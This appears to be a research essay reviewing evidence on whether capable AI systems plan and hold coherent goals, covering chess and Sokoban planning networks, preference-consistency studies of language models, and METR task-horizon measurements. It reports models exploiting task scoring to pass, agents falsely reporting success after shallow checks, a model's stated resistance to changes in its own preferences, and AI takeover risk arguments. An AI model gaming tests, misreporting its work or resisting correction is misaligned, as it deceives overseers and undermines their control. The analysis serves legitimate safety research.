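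Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each square, so Jenner and colleagues could change one square at a time. They ran the network on a slightly altered position, copied the activations for a single square into its run on the real position, and measured how much this lowered the odds it gave to the right move. Changing the square of White's move after next, h4 in the example, had an unusually large effect, enough on average to cut a 50 per cent probability of playing the right move to 13 per cent. The most influential of the unrelated squares had less than a third of that effect, measured in log odds.

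They also found a single connection that carried information from the later move's square back to the earlier one. In more than a tenth of puzzles, cutting this one connection, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, lowered the odds of the right move by at least as much as a fall in probability from 50 to 18 per cent. A simple probe could identify White's later move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same probe on an untrained network.

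This is direct evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them, but not yet that it fully plans, because Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles that had more than one good line. Interfering with the squares of one line often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it had considered both. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, though the trace of the seventh was faint. How much the network looked ahead depended heavily on the type of position.

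However, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek later found, in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), that Leela's network sometimes finds the right move and then abandons it. They worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones chosen by nearly the same criteria. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions, and in 97 per cent of them the network's own value estimate favoured the right move.

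The late layers appear to have overridden the calculation in favour of safe play. Most of the right moves began a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. The full engine also solved them when given enough search.

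In the forgotten puzzles, then, Leela's network predicts the effects of its moves but doesn't use those predictions to choose a move, which is only half of goal-directed reasoning. Its overall strength seems to come from a mixture of calculation and habit, in which habit sometimes overrides calculation, so its success shouldn't be credited to goal-directed reasoning alone.

### Planning that nobody built in

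Leela's network learned to look ahead, perhaps unsurprisingly, since it learned from a search. A better test is Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned Sokoban from reward alone. Its designers gave it no search procedure or model of the game, but its memory was laid out like the game's grid and it could run several rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues decided in advance that they would say the network was planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

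Bush and colleagues trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square, whether and from which direction the player would later step onto it, and whether and in which direction the player would later push a box off it. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when one turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the routes became more accurate, as if the network had used the extra time to plan.

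Bush and colleagues altered the plan to test whether it guided the network's behaviour. They made 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, then edited the network's activations to represent the long path. In the best case, the network solved the level by the long path 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for random edits of a similar size. Edits to a box's route worked 80.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 per cent for random ones. The plan was therefore guiding the behaviour. It also appeared in training at about the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra thinking time.

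Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a network of the same design in more detail. They found 59 channels in its memory that stored future movements, such as "a box on this square will go right". Erasing what these channels had carried over from earlier moves reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. The connections between channels encoded how each move changes a position, which is part of a model of the game. When a route ran into a wall, a negative signal travelled back along it and erased the last few steps, leaving room for another route.

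Four more networks, trained separately, had the same kind of mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues understood it well enough to make it work on a larger board. The original network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they made the connections that lengthen routes 1.4 times as strong.

I think this is the best evidence from any artificial system for the necessity claim. Training the network to succeed at a hard task produced planning, though nobody told it to plan or showed it a planner's moves. It also formed workable plans in some unfamiliar levels, with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared, though Bush and colleagues report examples of this, not success rates.

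Still, this evidence doesn't show that planning is necessary. Erasing the plan shows that *this* network relies on it, but another network might do the same task without one. The research also has a selection problem, because Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead, while Bush and colleagues picked a network that already behaved like a planner. These choices made sense for testing whether networks *can* learn to plan, but they don't show how often successful networks do. Sandmann and colleagues cite other work in which networks do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than the general method one might have expected. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network of a more ordinary design and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

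### People and their habits

People can reason towards goals, but they do much of what they do out of habit. To tell the two apart in animals, psychologists train a rat to press a lever for food, put it off the food by making it ill, and then test whether it still presses when the lever delivers nothing. After moderate training, rats tend to press less, which suggests that they were pressing to get the food. After very long training, they often keep pressing anyway, much as a person who has changed jobs might drive to the old office out of habit.

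Someone who spends ten years building a business relies on habit for most of the work. Planning matters when the habits stop working, for example because a customer goes bankrupt or a law changes. This fits the argument that surprises, more than a project's length, make goal-directed reasoning useful. Of all the examples, human projects give the clearest evidence of handling new situations by thinking ahead. They don't support the idea that success requires expected utility maximisation, since people succeed with preferences that violate the axioms. Grace also observes that people often have goals for years ahead but seldom for a hundred years.

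Humanity is a small sample, though. Every successful human project used the same kind of brain, so these projects are not independent tests of how to build a mind.

Nobody planned most of what humanity has achieved over the long run, either. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do more because he inherits thousands of years of other people's discoveries through books, tools, customs and institutions. Similarly, a factory's owner benefits from its designers' thinking, even if nobody could now write all of it down.

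Each discovery along the way may have involved planning, but the people who first smelted copper were not working towards Bob's refrigerator. The long-term outcome came from many short-term goals and a way of keeping the results. This weakens the inference from human success to *long-term* goals much more than it weakens the claim that someone had to reason towards some goal, because most of the pieces came from people trying to solve an immediate problem.

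### Evolution

Natural selection produces complicated results over very long periods without representing any outcome. Organisms vary, some variants leave more offspring, and their traits become more common. Yet eyes have evolved many times in separate lineages, and sharks and dolphins evolved similar streamlined bodies from very different ancestors. Over a limited range, evolution shows something like behavioural goal-directedness, and people often predict its results well by asking what an organism would need.

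Natural selection can overcome obstacles that no ancestor has met, without any organism working out how. When a company introduces a new synthetic antibiotic, bacteria are so numerous that one may already have a mutation that lets it survive. If each bacterium has a one-in-a-billion chance of carrying such a mutation, a population of ten billion has a 99.995 per cent chance of containing at least one survivor. Bacteria have evolved resistance to nearly every antibiotic in wide use.

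So a process can deal with surprises without foresight, by making an enormous number of attempts and letting almost all of them fail. This works when each attempt takes few resources, failures don't end the process, and something preserves what worked. A contractor can't build a school this way, because he can't make billions of attempts. The necessity claim can therefore hold only for outcomes like the school, where there are few chances and each one matters.

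Evolution also can't be directed towards a chosen result. It favours whatever reproduces now, even when a worse design today would lead to a better one later. In a giraffe, the nerve that controls the voice box runs from the brain down the neck, loops round an artery near the heart and comes back up, a detour of several metres. The route was short in the giraffe's fish-like ancestors. An engineer who could look ahead would have rerouted the nerve, but evolution lengthened it little by little because it had no way to disconnect the nerve and start again.

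*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* cites human wants as evidence for its thesis, but humans are only one lineage. Bacteria, grasses and fungi have lasted as long as we have without planning anything, and Grace points out that elephants have not in any sense beaten gnats. Long-term survival plainly doesn't require goal-directed reasoning. Planning looks more important for building a bridge, but humans are almost the only species that has tried to build bridges on request, so we have little evidence of how species that don't plan would do.

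### Firms and states

Organisations can pursue a goal for longer than any of their members. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, the Dutch government began a system of dams and barriers that it finished in 1997. Halfway through, fishermen and environmentalists objected to a solid dam across one estuary, and the engineers replaced it with a barrier of movable gates that close only in a storm. The engineers adapted the plan to new circumstances while still aiming to keep the sea out. They did this by goal-directed reasoning, predicting water levels and choosing designs accordingly. But the goal was spread over laws, budgets and several generations of officials, so no one person had to hold it for all 44 years.

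The same governments are often inconsistent. For years the European Union subsidised tobacco growing while it paid for campaigns against smoking. An observer could predict each policy by assuming that somebody was pursuing a goal, but pursuing both would not maximise any sensible utility function over results. Companies are similar. Grace describes them as large, powerful systems that do things far beyond any individual and are definitely goal-directed, although we have only a vague idea of their goals and don't assume that those goals are coherent. Companies are therefore good evidence that power doesn't require anything close to expected utility maximisation.

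Organisations are weaker evidence about foresight than business histories make them seem. Suppose 1,024 companies each bet every year on which of two technologies will win, and go bankrupt if they are wrong. If they all guess at random, about one will be right ten years running, and journalists may attribute its success to its founder's vision. Real companies do plan, and planning presumably helps, but a record that contains only the survivors would look much the same if planning helped very little.

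Grace uses corporations to raise a broader objection. If we replace "superhuman AI system" with "corporation" in the usual argument for catastrophe, most of the steps still seem to work. Corporations are goal-directed because that is profitable, their goals don't match humanity's, and they seek power. Yet few people expect corporations to end the world. Grace says that if they are safe because they are made of people, or not clever enough, or not coherent enough, anyone making the argument about AI needs to state these conditions and show that AI won't meet them.

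I think she is right that the argument needs the extra step, and that the step is easier to supply for some of these conditions than for others. Coherence may not distinguish the two cases, because the pressure towards it seems weak, but the people inside a company probably do. To do something terrible, a company has to find employees who will carry it out, and any of them can refuse, resign or call a journalist. If it replaced most of them with AI systems, it would keep its goals but lose much of that restraint, unless the systems were also willing to refuse.

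## Do language models have coherent preferences?

If greater capability makes a system's preferences more consistent, stronger language models should give contradictory answers less often than weaker ones. Researchers can test this by putting the same thousands of questions to models of many sizes. The results so far depend on which questions they ask and what they count as consistent.

Papers on language models often call preferences "coherent" when they are nearly complete and transitive, or when they fit a single ranking. Expected utility theory requires more, so we call these weaker properties "consistency" below.

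### Turning answers into utilities

Researchers usually measure a model's preferences with a *forced choice*. They describe two outcomes in a prompt, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and receiving a kayak, and tell the model to answer only "A" or "B". They repeat each question and swap the order of the options, since a model may favour one of the letters. If the model picks the kayak in 7 of 20 trials, its estimated probability of preferring the kayak is 35 per cent.

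They then fit a *random-utility model*, which assumes that an outcome's utility varies somewhat from one trial to the next. In the Thurstonian version, each outcome's utility follows a normal distribution. If outcomes $a$ and $b$ have means $m_a$ and $m_b$ and variances $v_a$ and $v_b$, the model chooses $a$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_a-m_b}{\sqrt{v_a+v_b}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

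Suppose three outcomes have mean utilities of 1.0, 0.4 and −0.2, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the first over the second 73 per cent of the time, the second over the third equally often, and the first over the third 88 per cent of the time. Researchers can therefore fit the utilities to choices between some pairs and use them to predict choices between the others. If the model usually chose the third outcome over the first, the 88 per cent prediction would be wrong.

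They can also look for cycles directly, or test whether the utility of a lottery matches the average utility of its prizes.

### Utility Engineering

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this method to 500 outcomes and 23 language models, 18 of them open-source. They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. More capable models did better on nearly every check:

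- They expressed stronger preferences and changed their answers less when the options swapped places.
- Their preferences contained fewer cycles. For three outcomes picked at random, the chance of a cycle fell below 1 per cent in the largest models, whereas coin tosses would produce one 25 per cent of the time.
- The fitted utilities predicted their other choices more accurately.
- The utilities they gave to lotteries came closer to the expected utility of the prizes. This held even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, for instance by comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election with victories by particular candidates.
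- In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", and that larger models increasingly use them to make decisions. The researchers found some of these values disturbing. For example, they calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed.

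The trend is consistent with the idea that capability brings coherence, but it has other possible causes. A small model that misunderstands many of the questions will contradict itself whatever it prefers. Larger models may also be better at reproducing rankings that are common in human writing, such as preferring money to asteroid impacts. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and they suspect this is due to shared training data. Neither explanation involves Grace's force towards goals, and nobody had been using money pumps to exploit the models' inconsistencies.

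A cycle rate of 1 per cent is also weaker evidence of coherence than it seems. Five hundred outcomes form about 20.7 million groups of three, so a rate just under 1 per cent would allow some 200,000 cycles. Some of these would come from near-ties that the model settles differently each time, but an exploiter needs only one cycle that persists.

### Changing the question

A month after *Utility Engineering*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell argued in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that many such results depend on the format of the question. They gave five leading models 180 survey questions and changed only the presentation, for example by listing "not at all important" first instead of last. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. In another experiment, models compared job applicants' cover letters, and their preferences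 changed when they had to explain their reasoning before giving a rating.

Khan and colleagues also retested how GPT-4o values lives in different countries. On a four-point scale that forced it to favour one country, the model again ranked some nationalities above others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries.

This shows that the forced choice contributed to the ranking, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o values all lives equally. Training could have taught it that neutrality is the acceptable answer to such questions, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny valuing some lives more than others if asked outright. Neither scale measures what GPT-4o would do if it had to allocate medicine between two countries.

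The two papers also treat the effect of option order differently. Mazeika and colleagues observed that GPT-4o picks "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever option comes first. In either order, it takes the money if the sum is $10,000 and the car if the sum is $1,000. They infer that the model always picks "A" to express indifference, and they found that averaging over both orders made the utilities fit better across many models. This is a reasonable explanation for choices between two outcomes of similar value, but it doesn't explain Khan and colleagues' survey results, where the model could have chosen any point on a scale and still gave a different answer when the scale was reversed.

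Wording can matter even more than order. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a voting problem in two logically equivalent versions. The models chose option B in 4.3 per cent of answers when the prompt emphasised the risk to the individual, and in 68.8 per cent when it emphasised cooperation. An agent with stable preferences over the results of the vote would have answered both versions the same way.

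Mazeika and colleagues had checked that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or placed the questions after long software logs. But a software log is no reason for a model to value anything differently, and a change of role might be. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that deployment context does shift a model's ranking of countries.

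Models' preferences can look more consistent when the choices are narrower. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) studied how models choose between investments and found broad support for treating them as agents with stable, measurable preferences. It also retrained an open model to have a chosen tolerance for risk, and the model's later choices closely matched the target. Developers may therefore be able to give a model consistent preferences in one area without waiting for general capability to produce them.

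### Ladders of value

Random groups of three outcomes are an easy test of consistency, because most contain outcomes that differ greatly in value. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) devised a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. One set runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death.

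A consistent model should become more likely, or at least no less likely, to choose the happiness over the alligator as the happiness increases. The model prefers great happiness to mild happiness, so if it also prefers mild happiness to the alligator and the alligator to great happiness, its preferences form a cycle. A ladder passes against a given alternative only if the model's probability of choosing the ladder's option over that alternative does not fall at any of the six steps.

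*Incoherent Values?*, an online presentation by the researchers' laboratory, MINT, reports that models judged which of two versions on the same ladder was better with 97.3 per cent accuracy. When they compared versions with the fixed alternatives, they passed only 59.5 per cent of the time. So the models could tell which version was better, but often failed to apply this when comparing the versions with something else.

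Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the largest model was not the most consistent:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that consistency doesn't emerge from underlying capability, and that time to reason matters more than size. The figures are evidence against a simple link between consistency and size, but weaker evidence against a link with capability, because reasoning helped all three and usually makes a model more capable too.

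The test is also strict, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge, because one small dip fails a whole ladder. However, a model that always chose the alligator would pass. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 per cent, but it had written the ladders, which may have given it an advantage.

Some cycles could arise even if every answer came from a consistent ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model switches between several rankings, and that researchers create cycles by pooling the answers. In the same way, the company board voted in a circle even though each member was consistent. If this is right, a user may encounter one consistent set of preferences in a single conversation and a different set the next day. An exploiter could still profit by making each trade in a new conversation.

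### Do the answers predict actions?

A model that chooses a painting to save from an imaginary fire is still only answering a question. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model works harder for outcomes it says it prefers.

They began by repeating the forced-choice procedure on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-out choices. This independently replicates the finding that a single ranking describes such choices well. They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Other language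 models judged the two entries without knowing which version each came from.

If the preferences worked as incentives, entries written for a preferred outcome should have won more often. They won 51.2 per cent of the time, excluding ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries won 76.8 per cent of the time when the prompt also urged the model to do its best, so the models had room to improve. A harmful outcome made entries worse, and they won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries written with no outcome on offer.

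The experiment undermines the inference from a consistent ranking to a motive that affects whatever the model is doing. It doesn't show that the models' preferences have no influence on anything. A conscientious human translator might care much more about one charity than another and still translate equally well for both. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences did match their advice on donations and the requests they refused.

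Models' stated preferences and their behaviour can also lead to different conclusions about how similar models are. Mazeika and colleagues found that stated preferences converged as models became more capable, but in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), models behaved differently from one another when they could act freely as agents.

### Consistent mistakes and scattered ones

Another line of research leaves preferences aside and asks whether a model makes the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether capable AI will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and split its error into two parts:

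$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It doesn't measure whether the model's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so a model could have perfectly consistent preferences and high error-incoherence, or the reverse.

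For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues score each automatic test as 1 if the model's program passes and 0 if it fails, and measure the squared distance from a perfect score. Suppose a task has two tests. Over ten runs, the model passes the first test eight times and never passes the second:

| Test | Average score | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
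| Second | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Both, averaged | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 13% |

On the first test, the average score is 0.2 below a perfect 1, so the squared bias is 0.04. Eight runs score 0.2 above the average and two score 0.8 below it, so the variance is 0.16. A better model that passed both tests eight times in ten would have a lower error (0.20 rather than 0.60) but a higher error-incoherence (80 per cent rather than 13). For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, as long as the model sometimes fails.

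Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of errors when models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Models often reason longer on harder questions, so the paper also compared runs on the same question. The longer runs again had higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in all but one. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign of error-incoherence rather than its cause.

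Among Qwen3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got bigger, their bias fell faster than their variance, as if they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Averaging several attempts reduces variance, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

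Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures probably won't look like the pursuit of a stable goal. Critics have objected to both this conclusion and the paper's measure of incoherence. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent, even though it almost never goes wrong. A rock would count as coherent because it does the same thing every time. The critique also says that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones.

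A reply on behalf of the researchers accepted that "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for AI safety. They had measured whether a model makes the same errors in separate runs, not whether its errors within one run fit together. This distinction matters for the argument about catastrophe because an AI that pursued one harmful goal in half of its runs and a different harmful goal in the other half would have high variance, but in any single run it could be as determined as an AI with only one goal.

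Bias is no better a measure of wrong goals. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a misconception rather than a goal of giving that answer. The tasks also had clearly correct answers, so Hägele and colleagues could not observe what happens when developers train a model on the wrong objective. They expect bias to dominate in that case, since a more capable model would fit the wrong objective more closely.

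### Gaps, rankings and drives

None of these experiments tests the completeness axiom. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but the axiom allows an agent to be indifferent between all outcomes. It rules out preferential gaps, which a forced choice hides by making the model pick an outcome. The random-utility model then places both outcomes on one scale and treats a fifty-fifty split as equal utility.

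GPT-4o's choice between $3,000 and a car could therefore reflect either indifference or a gap. Raising the sum to $10,000 doesn't distinguish them, because a large enough improvement can make the model prefer the money even if it had a gap. Researchers could instead add $50. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent, it should then take the money in both orders. If it kept picking whichever option was labelled "A" at $3,050, $3,200 and $3,500, while reliably preferring the larger of any two of those sums, that would be evidence of a gap. Thornley showed that such a gap need not make the model exploitable.

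Even a complete and consistent ranking of outcomes would not give a model any drive to bring about the ones at the top, just as a film critic can rank films without wanting to make one. A model with such a ranking may do nothing until somebody asks it another question. Inconsistent answers don't rule out a drive either, any more than they do in people. A model that gives inconsistent answers about its preferences may still keep working on a software fault until every test passes.

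## Do language-model agents that finish long tasks pursue goals?

Hadshar reviewed the case for AI risk in 2023 and found limited evidence that any AI system was goal-directed. One of the six researchers she interviewed suggested that language models might be particularly unsuited to pursuing goals. But some interviewees pointed out that a model able to imitate people can imitate people pursuing goals, and that AI systems were clearly becoming more autonomous. Hadshar didn't offer this as a thorough survey, and she interviewed nobody who was sceptical of existential risk from AI.

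AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence* summarises one of those conversations, so it isn't an independent assessment. Krakovna, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, had seen no convincing evidence of goal-directedness in language models. She thought it was hard to distinguish a system that pursues a goal from one whose learned rules of thumb happen to achieve it. She also thought the systems of the time weren't goal-directed enough to show power-seeking. If she was right, the absence of power-seeking in 2023 was weak evidence about later systems.

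Language models can now do far longer tasks than they could when Soares argued that ability at long tasks and wanting things are nearly the same fact. If he was right, the models should also have become more goal-directed.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress on long tasks by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper, gives the example of speeding up a Python program with a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours. A model with an eight-hour horizon should succeed at about half of tasks of that length. It may finish them in much less than eight hours, and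 its horizon doesn't mean that it can run a project unsupervised for a working day.

METR gives a model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If $t$ is how long a task takes a person and $h$ is the model's 50 per cent horizon, the chance of success is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and an invented $\beta$ of 1, the model succeeds at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks.

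| Model | Date | METR's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Two months later METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Even so, the horizon grew more than tenfold in about a year.

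METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so measuring it requires tasks long enough for the model to fail. Claude Mythos Preview had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. A model that passes nearly all of them would get similar results whether its horizon was 20 hours or 200.

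The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR published in June 2026 and described as not robust, also depends on how one scores cheating. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves eight properly, gets a passing score on four more by exploiting the scoring, and fails the rest. With $\beta$ at 1, the horizon is:

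- 24 hours if the four exploits count as successes, since the model passes 60 per cent of the tasks
- 16 hours if the testers leave those four runs out
- about 11 hours if the exploits count as failures

For a customer who wants to know whether the work will get done, it makes sense to count a run as a failure if the model got a passing score some other way. But a model that does this when the work is too hard may be more goal-directed than one that gives up, so the most goal-directed model could have the lowest of these figures.

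A longer horizon doesn't require more determination, either. Cozmin Ududec, of the UK's AI Security Institute, noticed that the horizons for 50 and 80 per cent success grow at the same rate. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025) treats a long task as a sequence of steps and multiplies their chances of success. This approach reproduced correlations between AI models that METR's original analysis had missed, but it did not explain the patterns among tasks.

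In the simplest version of such a model, every step has the same chance of going wrong. If that chance is 1 per cent, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing 69 steps, and halving the chance of error doubles the number of steps to 138. The 80 per cent horizon is about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, whatever the chance of error. An agent could double its horizon by recovering from more of its mistakes, as we would expect from Soares's argument, or by making fewer of them, and we can't tell which from the time horizon alone.

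Agents also still fail to recover in some long tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested nine frontier models on 69 software projects, each with 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's own earlier code. An attempt succeeded only if every step received full credit. The models often passed individual steps but seldom completed a project. This is partly arithmetic, since an agent with a 90 per cent chance of passing each step would complete a ten-step project only 35 per cent of the time.

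The failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. An agent trying hard to meet the specification would have looked for ways its code might fall short. These agents may have been trying to do that and done it badly, or they may have learned in training to aim for something that looked finished.

### Do more capable models try harder?

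Everitt and colleagues compare what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow. In the spring of 2025, they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One task was to build a tall tower from blocks of uncertain height, and another was to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version of the second task, the models also had to build the towers, while the simulation replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and sometimes added an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to its replies.

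Everitt and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. They found no strong relationship between how capable a model was and how goal-directed it was. GPT-4o, for example, was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks but did no better than the other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway.

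The models came in roughly the same order on all four of the main tasks. The order was similar when the researchers made a half-built tower collapse to see whether the model would start again, although the Gemini models didn't fit. So the scores seem to reflect a fairly stable trait. But the correlation covers only eight models, all now old, and Everitt and colleagues had to leave out reasoning models because these kept inventing the simulation's replies. The measure also divides by ability, so if a model gets better at the parts of a task but not at the whole, its score falls even if it is trying as hard as before.

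In one part of the research, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its block towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The effect was largest with five blocks, but even the encouraged model fell far short of what it could do. A sentence in the prompt can therefore change how fully a model uses its abilities.

In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (NeurIPS 2025), Brown, Du Toit and colleagues hypothesized that success at long tasks depends on simpler traits such as persistence, dexterity and adaptability. They designed short artificial tests of these traits and compared agents' results with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. Results on a simple adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8.

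We would expect this correlation if the necessity claim is true and adaptability helps an agent get past obstacles. But a newer model tends to be better at almost everything, so its adaptability and SWE-bench score could rise together without either causing the other. One test takes only about ten steps and still correlated strongly with much longer ones, which suggests that many of the tests may measure the same general competence. To show that adaptability matters, someone would have to change it, for example by training a model on the adaptability test alone, and see whether the model then fixed more software bugs. Brown and colleagues present their results as preliminary, and their predictions of SWE-bench scores had large margins of error.

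### What happens inside an agent

In their maze experiment, Arghal and colleagues tested a single model, GPT-OSS-20B. The share of its steps that were optimal fell as the mazes became larger and more complicated, from 97 per cent in mazes 7 squares wide to 79 per cent in mazes 15 squares wide. When the model had to pass through a locked door to reach the goal, it fetched the key and finished every time. It could therefore pursue an instrumental goal when the maze required one.

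The model also went after keys that it didn't need. In one set of mazes, two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent, compared with 76 per cent in the same mazes without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. The researchers intervened by adding the key and keeping everything else the same, and the results suggest that the model was following both the goal in its prompt and a habit from training.

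The evidence from inside the model is mostly correlational. One probe could recover the contents of about 70 per cent of squares from the model's activations, and another could identify its next move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. Longer plans were much harder to recover. The best probe got the first five moves right in 7 per cent of cases, though guessing would be right in only 0.1 per cent.

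Fifty-eight per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map that the probe recovered. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a mistaken picture of the maze explains many of the model's errors. That is plausible, but some of these moves would be right on the map by chance, since two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal. The model's moves also fitted the real maze better than the recovered map, which suggests that the map leaves out some of the information that the model uses.

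To test whether these representations cause the model's behaviour, Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from a run in which the goal or the model was in a different place. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Replacing single layers at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect. So researchers can read information about a goal and a plan from this model's activations, but they haven't shown that the model uses that information to choose its actions. Bush and colleagues did show this for the Sokoban network.

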